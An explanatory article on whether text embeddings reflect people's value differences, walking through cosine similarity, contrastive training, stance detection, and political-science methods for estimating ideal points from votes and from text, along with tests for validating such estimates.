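# Whether text embeddings capture the ways people's values differ

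## What embeddings measure and what value differences are

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a model called an encoder assigns to a passage of text so that a program can compare passages by the distance between their vectors. Search tools use embeddings to find passages that answer a query, and analysts use them to sort large collections of text into groups. Researchers and online platforms also embed what people write about political or moral questions and treat a short distance between two texts as agreement between the writers. Whether that interpretation is justified depends on how an encoder decides where to place a text and on what it means for two people to differ in their values.

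### From text to vector

An encoder cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with one vector per token. A neural network then adjusts each token's vector according to the tokens around it, so that "bank" beside "river" ends up with different numbers from "bank" beside "loan". Finally, the encoder combines the token vectors into one. As is commonly done, the encoders in *Neurograf v1* (2026), which documents a family of Romanian language models, average the final token vectors coordinate by coordinate and rescale the result to length one. Google's encoder in *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) also averages them, then passes the average through another learned layer that outputs 3,072 numbers, none of which has an assigned meaning.

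The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the products. The denominator divides out their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For vectors of length one, ranking by cosine gives the same order as ranking by straight-line distance.

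A toy encoder has two coordinates. The first records how much a text concerns rent control, and the second records which side it takes, positive for and negative against. No real encoder guarantees coordinates with such meanings. Text A argues for rent control and sits at (4, 1). Text B argues against it and sits at (4, −1). Text C mentions rent control in passing, favours it, and sits at (1, 1). The cosine of A and B is (16 − 1)/17, or 0.88, and the cosine of A and C is 5/√34, or 0.86. A is therefore closer to B, which takes the opposite side, than to C, which takes the same side, because the subject A and B share adds 16 to the numerator of their cosine and their disagreement subtracts only 1.

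In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) split the cosine the same way for vectors of any size. It is the sum of two equally weighted parts, one carrying stance and values and the other carrying everything else. The second part is nuisance variation, meaning differences irrelevant to the disagreement one wants to measure. The size of each part in a real encoder depends on training.

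### What contrastive training brings together

Averaging token vectors does not by itself give good distances between texts. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) recounts that averages from ordinary language models failed on similarity tasks, so developers built contrastively trained encoders.

Contrastive training starts from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. For each pair, the program computes the cosine of the first text with its true partner and with a number of alternatives. Training then adjusts the network to lower this quantity, the loss:

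loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

Here s₊ is the cosine with the true partner, the sum is over the partner and all the alternatives, and τ is the temperature, a small constant that *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) sets to 0.02. The loss is low when the partner's cosine is higher than that of every alternative.

What an encoder learns depends on where the alternatives come from. The source that needs the least computation is the batch, the group of pairs that the program processes in one step. In a batch of B pairs, as *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains, the partners of the other B − 1 texts serve as the alternatives. The Neurograf encoders train on 48 pairs at a time, so each text has 47 alternatives. If the pairs come from a broad collection, most alternatives will be about a different subject. Suppose the cosine similarity of each alternative is 0.3 lower than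 that of the true partner. At a temperature of 0.02, each alternative then weighs exp(−15) as much as the partner, about three ten-millionths, and the loss is roughly 0.00001. An encoder that matches subjects well can therefore bring the loss close to zero, and further training does little to make it separate a supporter of a proposal from an opponent.

Developers therefore add hard negatives, texts that resemble the right partner but are wrong. *Gemini Embedding 2* includes one in some of its training examples. After a broad first stage, *Giga-Embeddings* drops the batch alternatives and compares each query with a fixed group of eight candidates. What a model learns from hard negatives depends on what makes them wrong, which varies with the data. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review the main kinds and argue that all of them favour surface meaning over stance.

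Retrieval data dominate large-scale training. In these data, a passage is wrong if it doesn't answer the query, and articles for and against a policy can both answer a query about it. Similarity data contain human scores for pairs of sentences. The scale in *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (2017), a standard benchmark, measures overlap in meaning and doesn't record which side a sentence takes. It runs from 0 for no overlap, through 1 for sentences only on the same topic, to 5 for sentences that mean the same thing.

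Inference data, which label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral, come closest to disagreement. Blair and colleagues note that one influential recipe, SimCSE, treats the contradictions as hard negatives. Such training pushes incompatible statements apart, but Sun and colleagues object that much of the data is shallow. They cite a pair in which one sentence describes a boy jumping on a skateboard and the other describes him doing a skateboarding trick. A contradiction about what is happening in a scene also differs from a dispute about what ought to be done, and only an experiment can show how far training on one carries over to the other.

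On at least one widely used test, an encoder scores higher by placing opposing arguments close together. The benchmark suite MTEB, which developers use to compare encoders, includes ArguAna, a retrieval task built from debates on the website idebate.org. The correct match for each argument is its counterargument. According to *SparseCL* (2024), a plain search for similar passages already does quite well on this task.

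In a pilot study, Sun and colleagues compared encoders with a baseline that only counts tokens. On P-Stance, a dataset for detecting a speaker's stance, the baseline reached 73.4 percent accuracy and Sentence-BERT, an early contrastively trained encoder, reached 72.9 percent. The best of the fourteen encoders, OpenAI's large model, reached 83.7 percent. Newer encoders therefore improve on counting tokens, though the baseline was already well above the 51.3 percent accuracy of random guessing.

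### Where dimensions of value difference come from

Political scientists and psychologists find value dimensions by asking many people many questions, or collecting many votes, and looking at which answers or votes correlate across people. They do not find them by studying what words mean.

Suppose eight people vote on three proposals: to raise the top rate of income tax, to admit more refugees, and to move the town library. Four approve both the tax and refugee proposals, and the other four reject both. Each group splits evenly on the library. If you know how someone voted on the tax, you can predict their vote on refugees perfectly, but it doesn't help you predict their vote on the library.

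Principal component analysis is a standard way to extract such a pattern. It treats each person as a point with one coordinate per question and finds the direction along which the points spread out most, called the first principal component. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. For the eight voters, the first component gives equal weight to the tax and refugee votes and none to the library vote, and it accounts for two thirds of the variation. The second component is the library vote alone, and it accounts for the rest.

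The first component is a small example of a value dimension. It links the two proposals because the same people approve of them, though the words "tax" and "refugee" have no meaning in common. Among eight other people, the two votes could be unrelated, or those who approve of one proposal could tend to reject the other, without any change in what the sentences mean. The same algebra works on embeddings, but then the points are texts, and the first component is whatever makes the texts differ most. In a mixed collection, that may well be their subject.

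The left-right dimension is the most familiar result of this approach. In many legislatures, a member's vote on the budget helps predict their votes on very different issues. With enough votes, researchers estimate the member's ideal point, which is their position on the dimension that links those issues.

The Inglehart-Welzel map uses survey answers to plot whole countries on two axes. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the first axis, from traditional to secular-rational values, measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The second, from survival to self-expression values, measures how free individuals are of obligations to kin when they plan their lives. In an analysis of ten survey indicators, the two axes account for more than 70 percent of the variation between countries. That figure concerns differences between national averages,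 so it doesn't show how well the axes capture differences between people in the same town. The survey organisation reports that every wave since the early 1980s has reproduced the two axes and that countries' relative positions have been remarkably stable. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) adds that independent studies have recovered similar structures.

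The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged values in a circle based on how important people rate them. Values that people tend to rank high together lie side by side, while those that tend to trade off, such as concern for the welfare of others and the pursuit of power, lie on opposite sides. Researchers who compared Schwartz's system with that of Inglehart and Welzel found that the two look more alike when one is rotated relative to the other. People's answers determine which items lie near each other, but the analyst partly chooses where to draw the axes and what to call them.

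### Four relations that "similar" can name

Two statements can be similar in topic, meaning, stance, or supporters. Stance is the side a text takes on a stated issue. Two statements have similar supporters when people who endorse one tend to endorse the other. Blair and colleagues call this preferential similarity, referred to here as preference similarity.

Two statements can share a topic and a stance but differ in meaning. An invented example is "Cannabis should be legal, because what adults do at home is no business of the state" and "Cannabis should be legal, because the tax on it would pay for more police", which give unrelated reasons. The sentences alone don't show whether the same people endorse both. A voter who distrusts the state might well approve of the first and reject the second. Only a count of votes can settle the question, and the result could differ in another country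 or decade.

The votes on tax and refugees showed the reverse, because they had the same supporters but different topics. Of the four relations, only having the same meaning normally implies the other three, and opinions that people write in their own words rarely mean exactly the same thing. Being nearly the same does not reliably imply them, because changing "legal" to "illegal" can reverse an opinion while leaving almost the whole sentence intact.

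Annotators face the same ambiguity when they score similarity. *C-STS* (2023) asks them to compare two sentences only on a stated condition. Under its guidelines, a sentence about "3" people and a sentence about "three" people are fully equivalent in the number of people, but the same pair may score low on another condition. Conventional embeddings give the pair a single cosine similarity for all conditions.

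Some recent encoders accept a written instruction along with the query, which should in principle determine the kind of similarity they measure. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested this by asking encoders for arguments that support or attack a given claim. Of the arguments that Qwen3-Embedding-8B returned before any extra training, 39.7 percent addressed the right claim from the wrong side. A search that matched the claim perfectly but ignored stance would return the wrong side about half the time if both sides had equally many arguments. Deleting the stance word from the instruction raised the cosine between the query and a wrong-sided argument by only 0.036 on average.

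### Three claims about embeddings and values

The statement that embeddings capture values can mean any of three things, and the evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

The weakest claim, presence, is that the vector contains information about the writer's values. This is easy to satisfy because two different sentences will almost never receive the same 3,072 numbers, so some rule, however complicated, could tell them apart.

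A stronger claim, called readout, is that a fairly simple model can learn from labelled examples to recover stance or values from the vector, including for texts and people not in the examples. In the toy encoder, the model would learn to ignore the first coordinate, which gives texts A and B a cosine of −1 and A and C a cosine of 1. Readout requires somebody to supply the labels or votes, and what a model learns from votes on rent control may not help with abortion.

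The strongest claim is that, without any such training, people who agree lie closer together in raw distance than people who disagree. This is false in the toy encoder, even though stance is present and trivial to read out. Stance can therefore still be present and readable when raw distance fails to reflect it, and a successful readout does not justify treating clusters of the unmodified vectors as camps.

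The raw-distance claim matters in practice for online deliberation. Polis, a platform where participants write short statements and vote on each other's, maps opinion by running a principal component analysis on the votes, so its map does not depend on embeddings. But many consultations collect text without votes, and even where people vote, nobody votes on every statement, so it is tempting to use text distance in place of the missing votes.

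*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) studies events where participants propose questions for a panel of experts and the organisers can pose only a few. Auditing whether a short list represents the participants requires knowing how much each person would value each question. The paper openly relies on embeddings for this, setting the value equal to the cosine between the embedding of the question and the embedding of the one the person proposed. The method is now part of a platform that has hosted hundreds of deliberations in more than 50 countries.

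As a check, they tested whether cosine separates duplicate from non-duplicate questions in a dataset from the website Quora. For the three encoders they tried, a random duplicate pair had a higher cosine than a random non-duplicate pair about 87 percent of the time. This tests whether cosine captures similarity of meaning, but the audit needs it to capture similarity of preferences. The difference may matter less for questions than for opinions, since a supporter and an opponent of a reform may both want to hear an expert discuss its cost. It would matter for a question that assumes one side is right.

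Other users group opinions by embedding them and looking for dense clusters. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) does this with contributions to citizen consultations on themes such as taxation and the ecological transition. *Talk to the City*, an open-source tool from the AI Objectives Institute, does it to map opinion from tweets and Polis results. Topic similarity is enough for sorting contributions by subject, but treating a cluster as a group of people who agree relies on the raw-distance claim. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) compared encoders with arrangements that stakeholders made themselves, and found that mismatches between the two carry through into the clusters.

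Other studies use average distance to measure diversity. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) had seven chat models answer 100 open-ended questions, extracted the individual opinions from the answers, and used the average cosine distance between them as the main measure of opinion diversity. Two other encoders ranked the experimental conditions in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.96, so the ranking is unlikely to be specific to one encoder. But encoders trained on similar data with similar methods can share a bias, and their agreement cannot show that opinions farther apart disagree more.

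In several studies of writing, researchers have found a higher average cosine similarity among texts by people who accept suggestions from a language model, and have taken this as a sign that the writers' ideas are converging. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* disputes that inference. Longer texts are closer together in the embedding space whatever they contain, so a group can look more uniform just because its members wrote more.

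## How positions are estimated from votes and words, and how the estimates are tested

Political scientists have estimated legislators' positions from their votes since the 1980s. Since the early 2000s, they have also used computers to estimate parties' positions from the words in their manifestos. Estimating positions from words is called text scaling. Researchers who estimate politicians' positions from embeddings of their writing usually check the results against positions estimated from votes. The long debate over text scaling has also produced tests that embeddings should pass.

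### Ideal points from votes

The standard model of voting places every legislator at an ideal point θ on a line. A bill offers a choice between two other points on the line: ζ, the policy that will hold if the bill passes, and ψ, the policy that will hold if it fails. The value of an outcome to the legislator falls with the square of its distance from θ, and a random term stands for everything else that influences the vote. The legislator votes yea when

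(θ − ψ)² − (θ − ζ)² + noise > 0

Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, derive the usual formula from this condition. Expanding the squares cancels θ² and leaves an expression that is linear in θ. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

P(yea) = Φ(α + βθ), where α = (ψ² − ζ²)/σ and β = 2(ζ − ψ)/σ

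Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The slope β depends on how far apart the two outcomes lie, and its sign shows which end of the line favours the bill. The intercept α raises or lowers support at every position. A legislator is equally likely to vote either way at θ = −α/β, the midpoint between the two outcomes. Gerrish and Blei (2012) call this the cut point in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, and they use the logistic function instead of Φ, which makes little difference in practice.

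Suppose a bill would move policy from 0 to 1, and σ is 2. Then α is −0.5, β is 1 and the cut point is 0.5. A legislator at −1 has a 7 percent chance of voting yea, one at 0 has a 31 percent chance, and one at 1 has a 69 percent chance.

Estimation infers legislators' unknown positions from their known votes. For example, suppose a legislator votes yea on a bill with a cut point of −0.5 and nay on a bill with a cut point of 0.5, where both cut points are already known and both bills have a known slope of 1. If the legislator's ideal point is 0, the probability of this pair of votes is 0.69 × 0.69, or 0.48. If it is 1 or −1, the probability is only 0.29. The best estimate is therefore 0.

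Now suppose another legislator votes yea on both bills. The farther right we place this person, the more probable the votes become, so the best estimate is infinitely far to the right. One remedy is a prior, an assumption made before looking at the votes about where ideal points tend to lie. With a standard normal prior, the most probable position is about 0.80. A real analysis has hundreds of legislators and bills, and the program estimates the bill parameters along with the ideal points.

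### What votes leave open

Doubling every ideal point and halving every slope changes no predicted probability. Neither does adding 3 to every ideal point and subtracting 3β from every intercept, or reversing the sign of every ideal point and every slope. Votes therefore don't determine the scale's unit, its zero or which end is left, so the analyst has to fix all three by convention. Burnham (2023), in *Semantic Scaling*, does so by giving the ideal points a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and by starting the estimation with known conservatives on the positive side.

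Nobody can therefore be "twice as conservative" as somebody else on such a scale, and a score of 0.4 in one legislature need not match 0.4 in another. To compare two legislatures, researchers need people or questions shared by both, such as a questionnaire that members of both have answered. Shifting a scale or changing its unit doesn't affect correlations, which is one reason almost every study reports them.

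With two or more dimensions, each ideal point and each bill slope becomes a vector, and the formula uses their dot product. Applying the same rotation to all the vectors doesn't change any dot product, so the votes determine where legislators are relative to each other but not the directions of the axes. The same was true of the survey-based value maps. Gerrish and Blei add that the first dimension usually lines up with party, but that interpreting any further dimension is painstaking.

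### NOMINATE and the Bayesian version

Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal introduced the method that became NOMINATE in 1985. Its scores for members of the United States Congress are the usual reference for American politicians. These scores come from DW-NOMINATE, a version that allows positions to change over time. Tausanovitch and Warshaw (2017) explain in *Estimating Candidates' Political Orientation in a Polarized Congress* that NOMINATE models the value a legislator places on an outcome as a bell curve around the legislator's ideal point, with logistic noise. A bell curve flattens out far from its centre, so a legislator who is far from both outcomes is nearly indifferent between them. If value instead fell with squared distance, the same legislator would care a great deal about which outcome was closer.

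Joshua Clinton, Simon Jackman and Douglas Rivers published the Bayesian version in 2004. It uses the squared-distance formula and puts normal priors on the ideal points and the bill parameters. A sampling program moves through possible sets of values, spending more time at sets that fit the votes and the priors well. After many thousands of steps, the average of the values visited for a legislator is the estimate of that legislator's position, and the spread of those values shows how uncertain the estimate is. Tausanovitch and Warshaw report that the results are almost identical to NOMINATE's. A later algorithm by Kosuke Imai and colleagues is much faster because it finds the most probable set of values directly.

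These models fit very well. Gerrish and Blei fitted a one-dimensional model to votes in the House of Representatives from 2009–2010, and it gave a probability above one half to 98 percent of the votes that members cast. However, the model was tested on the same votes it was fitted to, and in recent Congresses a member's party alone predicts over 90 percent of the variation in votes.

### Positions from word counts

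Legislators vote on the same list of bills, and each vote is clearly for or against. Speakers choose their own subjects, and their words don't clearly count for or against a position. Most of the words in a speech are there because of its subject or English grammar, so every text scaling method needs an assumption that lets an analyst separate the speaker's position from these other influences.

Wordscores, which Michael Laver, Kenneth Benoit and John Garry published in 2003, starts from reference texts whose positions the analyst supplies. A word's score is the average position of the reference texts, weighted by the word's relative frequency in each. A new text's position is the average score of its words. Suppose a left-wing manifesto has position −1 and a right-wing one has position 1, and "workers" makes up 8 of every thousand words in the first and 2 in the second. The left-wing manifesto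 then gets four fifths of the weight, and the word scores −0.6. "The", equally frequent in both, scores 0. Because most words appear at similar rates in the reference texts, the raw scores of new texts bunch near the middle, and analysts usually rescale them to spread them out.

The method relies on words having the same political weight in the new texts as in the reference texts. Differences in topic can easily break this assumption. If the right-wing manifesto contains a long chapter on farming and the left-wing one does not, "tractor" will score close to 1, and a left-wing party that writes about farmers will look right-wing.

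Wordfish, by Jonathan Slapin and Sven-Oliver Proksch (2008), needs no reference texts. It treats the count of word v in text i as a random draw around an expected count, and sets

log(expected count) = aᵢ + bᵥ + ηᵥxᵢ

Here aᵢ adjusts for the length of the text, bᵥ adjusts for how common the word is, xᵢ is the text's position, and ηᵥ is how strongly use of the word rises or falls with position. As in the vote model, the right-hand side is an intercept plus a slope times a position. The method chooses one number per text to explain as much of the variation in wording as possible, so it works as intended only if the texts differ mainly in position.

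If some members of a chamber speak about hospitals and others about defence, "hospital" might be twenty times as frequent in the health speeches as in the defence speeches, while "bureaucrat" might be only one and a half times as frequent on the right as on the left. The best-fitting xᵢ would then separate health from defence rather than left from right. Principal component analysis of embeddings from a mixed collection has the same problem. Burnham cites two studies in which Wordfish did poorly, one on social media posts and the other, by Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart, on legislators' press releases.

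An obvious repair is to compare people only when they discuss the same thing. Wordshoal, by Benjamin Lauderdale and Alexander Herzog, fits Wordfish separately to each debate and then combines the results into one position per speaker, so it needs texts that somebody has already sorted by debate. Vafa, Naidu and Blei (2020), in *Text-Based Ideal Points*, instead estimate topics and positions together. For a text d by an author at position x, the expected count of word v is

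Σₖ tₐₖ · wₖᵥ · exp(x · ηₖᵥ), with a = d

where the sum runs over topics, tₐₖ is how much the text deals with topic k, and wₖᵥ is how often a neutral author would use the word on that topic. The exponential term adjusts for politics. If "constitution" has η = 0.5 in the topic of guns, an author at 1 uses it about 2.7 times as often as an author at −1 when both talk about guns. The method needs no party labels and no votes. Its assumption is framing: on a given topic, people of different politics choose different words.

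Vafa and colleagues compared the three methods with ideal points estimated from senators' votes. In each cell below, the first number is the ordinary correlation, and the number in brackets is the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the senators.

| Texts | Wordfish | Wordshoal | Text-based ideal points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches, 111th Senate | 0.47 (0.45) | 0.61 (0.64) | 0.79 (0.73) |
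| Speeches, 112th Senate | 0.52 (0.53) | 0.60 (0.56) | 0.86 (0.85) |
| Speeches, 113th Senate | 0.69 (0.64) | 0.45 (0.44) | 0.87 (0.84) |
| Tweets, 114th Senate | 0.87 (0.80) | not applicable | 0.94 (0.84) |

Allowing for topics clearly helps, most of all with speeches, but what a speaker mentions within a topic can still be mistaken for a position. Jeff Sessions, whose voting record was conservative, gave a speech attacking DACA, a programme that lets people who came to the United States illegally as children work there. The model placed his speeches near the centre. On the topics of that speech, an author at the liberal extreme would be expected to use "DACA" 1.04 times and one at the conservative extreme 0.04 times. Because word counts don't record whether he supported or opposed the programme, naming it moved his estimated position to the left.

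Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican who tweeted about equal pay for women, ranked as the 11th most extreme senator by her votes but the 43rd by her tweets. A senator at the liberal end would use the hashtag "#EqualPay" about 20 times as often as one at the conservative end.

Burnham's Semantic Scaling first uses a language model to classify whether each sentence or tweet supports or opposes something the analyst has specified, such as gun control. A version of the vote model adapted to counts then estimates ideal points from these stances. For 433 members of the 117th Congress, the estimates from 425,028 sentences and tweets correlate at 0.95 with DW-NOMINATE. But the analyst has to choose the issues, and a different list can produce a different scale.

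### Seven tests

Work on validating these estimates suggests seven things to ask of any measure of position, including one made from embeddings.

1. The estimates correlate with expert, vote-based or survey-based measures of the same position.
2. They do not correlate with traits that have nothing to do with the position, such as dialect or length of text.
3. They predict choices that played no part in the estimation, such as later votes.
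4. They match the judgment of people who read the texts.
5. They change little when the analyst varies arbitrary steps in preparing the data.
6. They come with a realistic margin of error.
7. They put members in the right order within each party.

Wordscores estimates have a poor record of agreeing with other measures. *Validating Wordscores* (Bruinsma and Gemenis, 2019) applied the method to the European election manifestos of 117 parties in 23 countries, on four dimensions of political conflict. The estimates correlated poorly with expert surveys and other measures based on human judgment. Those measures also predicted a party's group in the European Parliament better than Wordscores did. An earlier paper, *Do they work?*, compared word-frequency methods with the hand-coded positions of American and British parties over time and found the results "not encouraging". A method that works for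 one set of texts may therefore fail on another, and Bruinsma and Gemenis urge researchers to validate it again in their own domain.

A high correlation with a trusted measure can also arise for the wrong reason. Burnham's example is the question "What do y'all think about Biden?", which expresses no opinion. "Y'all" is more common in the American South, where views of Joe Biden are more negative, so a method based on word counts may treat the word as a sign of hostility to him. In a national sample, that mistake would raise the correlation with ideology. It would show up only among people who share a region but differ in their politics, or who share their politics but live in different regions. Researchers therefore need to test separately for unwanted correlations.

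For prediction, Tausanovitch and Warshaw measure how far a score improves on knowing the party:

improvement over party = (errors using party alone − errors using the score) / errors using party alone

Suppose that party alone mispredicts 80 of 1,000 votes and a new score mispredicts 74. Both methods look excellent when judged by accuracy, at 92.0 and 92.6 percent, but the score removes only 6 of the 80 errors, an improvement over party of 7.5 percent. In the House, the two best alternatives to roll-call scores achieved improvements of 7.8 and 8.4 percent in the one Congress for which both were available. One used politicians' Twitter followers and the other used survey respondents' perceptions of the politicians. These improvements were little more than half of what DW-NOMINATE achieved, although DW-NOMINATE has an advantage because it is estimated from the same votes it is used to predict.

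A harder version of the test uses only scores from before candidates entered the House. Within either party, none of these scores predicted more than about a third of the variation in candidates' later DW-NOMINATE scores. Past votes in a state legislature predicted individual House votes comparatively well, but few candidates have such a record.

*Validating Estimates of Latent Traits from Textual Data Using Human Judgment as a Benchmark* (Lowe and Benoit, 2013) points out that statistical models of text rest on unrealistic assumptions about how people produce it. One way to find out whether these assumptions distort the estimates is to compare them with the judgments of human readers.

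To compare two methods of estimating ideology, Burnham scored 10,000 Twitter users with Semantic Scaling, which applies a language model to their tweets, and with Tweetscores, which uses the accounts they follow. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9. For the 100 users on whom the methods differed most, a research assistant read 25 political tweets from each and judged whether the user was liberal, moderate or conservative. Those judgments had a correlation of 0.75 with Semantic Scaling and 0.18 with Tweetscores. The comparison is useful because it covers only cases where the choice of method matters. But it somewhat favours Semantic Scaling, because the assistant also judged people by their tweets and never saw whom they followed. If a person's tweets misrepresented their politics, both the assistant's judgment and the Semantic Scaling score would be wrong.

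The stability of an estimate depends on seemingly minor decisions about how to prepare the text. Before counting words, an analyst decides whether to merge "tax" with "taxes", which common words to drop and how rare a word must be to be ignored. Matthew Denny and Arthur Spirling, whom Burnham cites, found that such decisions can change results significantly. An analyst who uses embeddings avoids most of these choices but has to make others, such as which encoder to use and where to cut a long speech.

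Wordfish calculates margins of error by treating word counts as independent draws once the text's position is fixed. If a clerk entered the same speech into the record twice, every count would double and the calculated margin of error would shrink by about 29 percent, even though the second copy adds no information about the speaker. Real speeches also repeat themselves, though less blatantly, so margins based on this assumption are usually too narrow.

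### The party-only baseline

Party accounts for so much of American voting that a measure can correlate strongly with DW-NOMINATE while capturing little besides party. Researchers can calculate the highest correlation that party alone could produce.

If the members of two equal-sized parties whose positions do not overlap are ranked together by true position on a scale from 0 to 1, the ranks are evenly spread, so their variance is 1/12. The left party fills the lower half, with a mean of 1/4, and the right party fills the upper half, with a mean of 3/4. Each party's mean is 1/4 away from the overall mean, so the variance between the parties is 1/16, three quarters of the total. The remaining 1/48 is variance within the parties.

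A bare party label gives all members of a party the same value. Its correlation with the true ranks is the square root of the share of variance that it explains:

√0.75 ≈ 0.87

Now take a continuous score that places every member of the left party to the left of every member of the right party. Its ranks divide into the same two halves. The covariance between its ranks and the true ranks is 1/16 from the difference between parties plus r/48 from within them, where r is the average within-party rank correlation. Dividing by the variance of 1/12 gives

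rank correlation = 0.75 + 0.25r

A score that orders the members of each party at random therefore still reaches 0.75, and one that orders them exactly backwards reaches 0.5. A score needs an r of about 0.46 to do as well as the party label alone. A score with a little real information about individuals can do worse than the label, which has none. This is because the label leaves members of the same party tied, while the score ranks them, and a mostly wrong ranking lowers the result more than a tie does.

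If one party holds a share p of the seats, the label's correlation becomes √(3p(1 − p)) and the score's correlation becomes 3p(1 − p) + p³r₁ + (1 − p)³r₂, where r₁ is the correlation within that party and r₂ is the correlation within the other. Modest differences in party size have little effect. The 114th Senate had 54 Republicans and 46 Democrats, counting the two independents who sat with the Democrats, so the label's baseline is 0.86.

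The tweet-based ideal points of Vafa and colleagues had an ordinary correlation of 0.94 with the vote-based ones, but a rank correlation of only 0.84. That is slightly below what party labels alone would reach if the parties' vote-based positions did not overlap. If the tweet-based scores separated the parties perfectly, which they very nearly did, the within-party rank correlation would be about 0.37. The rank correlation was also no higher than a party label's in the three Senates whose speeches they analysed. Recovering the party divide from words, without party labels, is a real success, but it is weaker evidence that the model can tell a moderate Democrat from a progressive one.

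Ordinary correlations are even less informative, because they rise as the parties move apart. If the party means are −1 and 1 and the standard deviation within each party is 0.3, the party label alone has a correlation of 0.96 with the true positions, slightly above Burnham's 0.95. Without a separate correlation for each party, readers can't tell how much of Burnham's figure is due to party.

Tausanovitch and Warshaw compared six measures of candidates' positions, which come from questionnaire answers, state legislative votes, Twitter followers, campaign donors, survey respondents and experts. None relies on the candidates' speeches. The measures typically assign more than 95 percent of candidates to the right party. Within the parties, the average correlation between two measures is 0.57 for Democrats and 0.42 for Republicans, so one measure explains about 33 percent of the variation in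 another among Democrats and 18 percent among Republicans.

These correlations may be low because the measures reflect different things, since donors, followers and voters may each respond to a politician for different reasons. Or the measures may all reflect one ideology, but with a lot of noise. If half the within-party variation in each of two measures were noise, their correlation would be only 0.5 even if they tracked exactly the same trait. We can't tell from the correlations which explanation is right, but it hardly matters to somebody who wants to use one measure in place of another.

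The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. According to DW-NOMINATE, nearly all of the growing distance between the parties in the House from 1980 to 2012 came from Republicans moving right. Scores based on campaign donors and scores based on questionnaires, which cover a shorter period, both attribute most of the movement to Democrats. The measures can also disagree about individual politicians. Dave Reichert, a Republican congressman, was among the most liberal members of his party by his votes in 2010 but in its conservative wing by his donors.

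### When the votes themselves mislead

So far, votes have served as the standard, which makes obvious sense because they decide what becomes law and voters can hold politicians to account for them. But the ideal points calculated from votes are estimates too, and their errors follow a pattern.

In the vote model, the probability of a yea either rises or falls all the way along the line, so it cannot be high in the middle and low at both ends. But legislators on the far left sometimes vote with the right against a left-wing bill because it does too little. Suppose a member's true position is −2, and a bill has an intercept of 0 and a slope of −1. Under the model, the probability that this member votes nay is 0.02. For a member at −1, it is 0.16, about seven times as high. Each such protest vote therefore pulls the member's estimated position towards the centre.

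Seo and colleagues describe how this affected the estimated positions of "the Squad", a group of progressive Democrats in the House. NOMINATE placed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to the right of 69 percent of Democrats in the 116th House. In November 2021, all six members of the group voted with conservative Republicans against an infrastructure bill because they wanted a stronger commitment to a larger package of social and climate spending. In May 2021, a bill to fund security at the Capitol had passed by 213 votes to 212, with three members of the group voting against it and the other three voting "present".

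To correct the estimates, Seo and colleagues add a shift γ for each combination of legislator and bill, so that P(yea) = Φ(α + βθ + γ). A penalty keeps nearly all the shifts at exactly zero. When a vote fits the rest of a member's record badly enough, γ accounts for the mismatch and the vote no longer moves the member's ideal point. This change places Ocasio-Cortez in the progressive wing. However, the shift depends only on how badly a vote fits, not on why the member cast it, so a sincere departure from the party on one issue could trigger a shift just as a protest vote does.

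Burnham doubts that there is a single correct answer. DW-NOMINATE fails for the Squad if the aim is to measure how extreme members' policy preferences are, but succeeds if the aim is to measure which party they prefer to vote with. Estimates from text can be ambiguous in the same way. When Burnham combined all his issues and all opinions about parties and leaders into one scale, the Squad again came out more moderate than most observers would expect, because its members criticise Democratic leaders more often than their colleagues do.

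Text sometimes indicates a politician's position better than votes do. Vafa and colleagues found that Bernie Sanders was the 17th most liberal senator by his votes and the most liberal by his speeches. One influential vote was on a 2015 bill to roll back surveillance powers under the Patriot Act. Sanders opposed the bill because it did not go far enough, but one Democrat and 30 Republicans also voted against it, almost all of them because they wanted no cuts to surveillance. A method that matched Sanders's vote-based position exactly would have repeated this error, so a lower correlation with votes isn't always a worse result.

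Party leaders also decide which bills reach the floor. Burnham points out that votes therefore provide little information about questions leaders prefer to avoid, and that the scores may poorly represent factions that don't control the agenda.

Even when every vote is sincere, a single dimension can hide what a politician thinks about particular issues. The model that fitted 98 percent of House votes in 2009–2010 fitted only 80.0 percent of those of Ron Paul, a Texas Republican, and 83.3 percent of those of Baron Hill, an Indiana Democrat. Paul consistently opposed American involvement in foreign military engagements, and Hill supported gun rights and was wary of government-run health care, so neither man was voting erratically. A single dimension makes someone with a strong conservative view on one issue and a strong liberal view on another look like a moderate, even though that person's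 views are very different from those of someone with mild views on both.

Gerrish and Blei's issue-adjusted ideal points allow a legislator's position to move with the subject of the bill:

P(yea) = σ((x + z · q)a + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, x is the legislator's usual position, and a and b are the bill's slope and intercept. The vector q gives the share of the bill that deals with each issue, and a topic model estimates it from the bill's text. The vector z gives the legislator's departure from x on each issue, and the prior keeps most of its entries close to zero. For a bill entirely about finance, the effective position is x plus the legislator's adjustment for finance.

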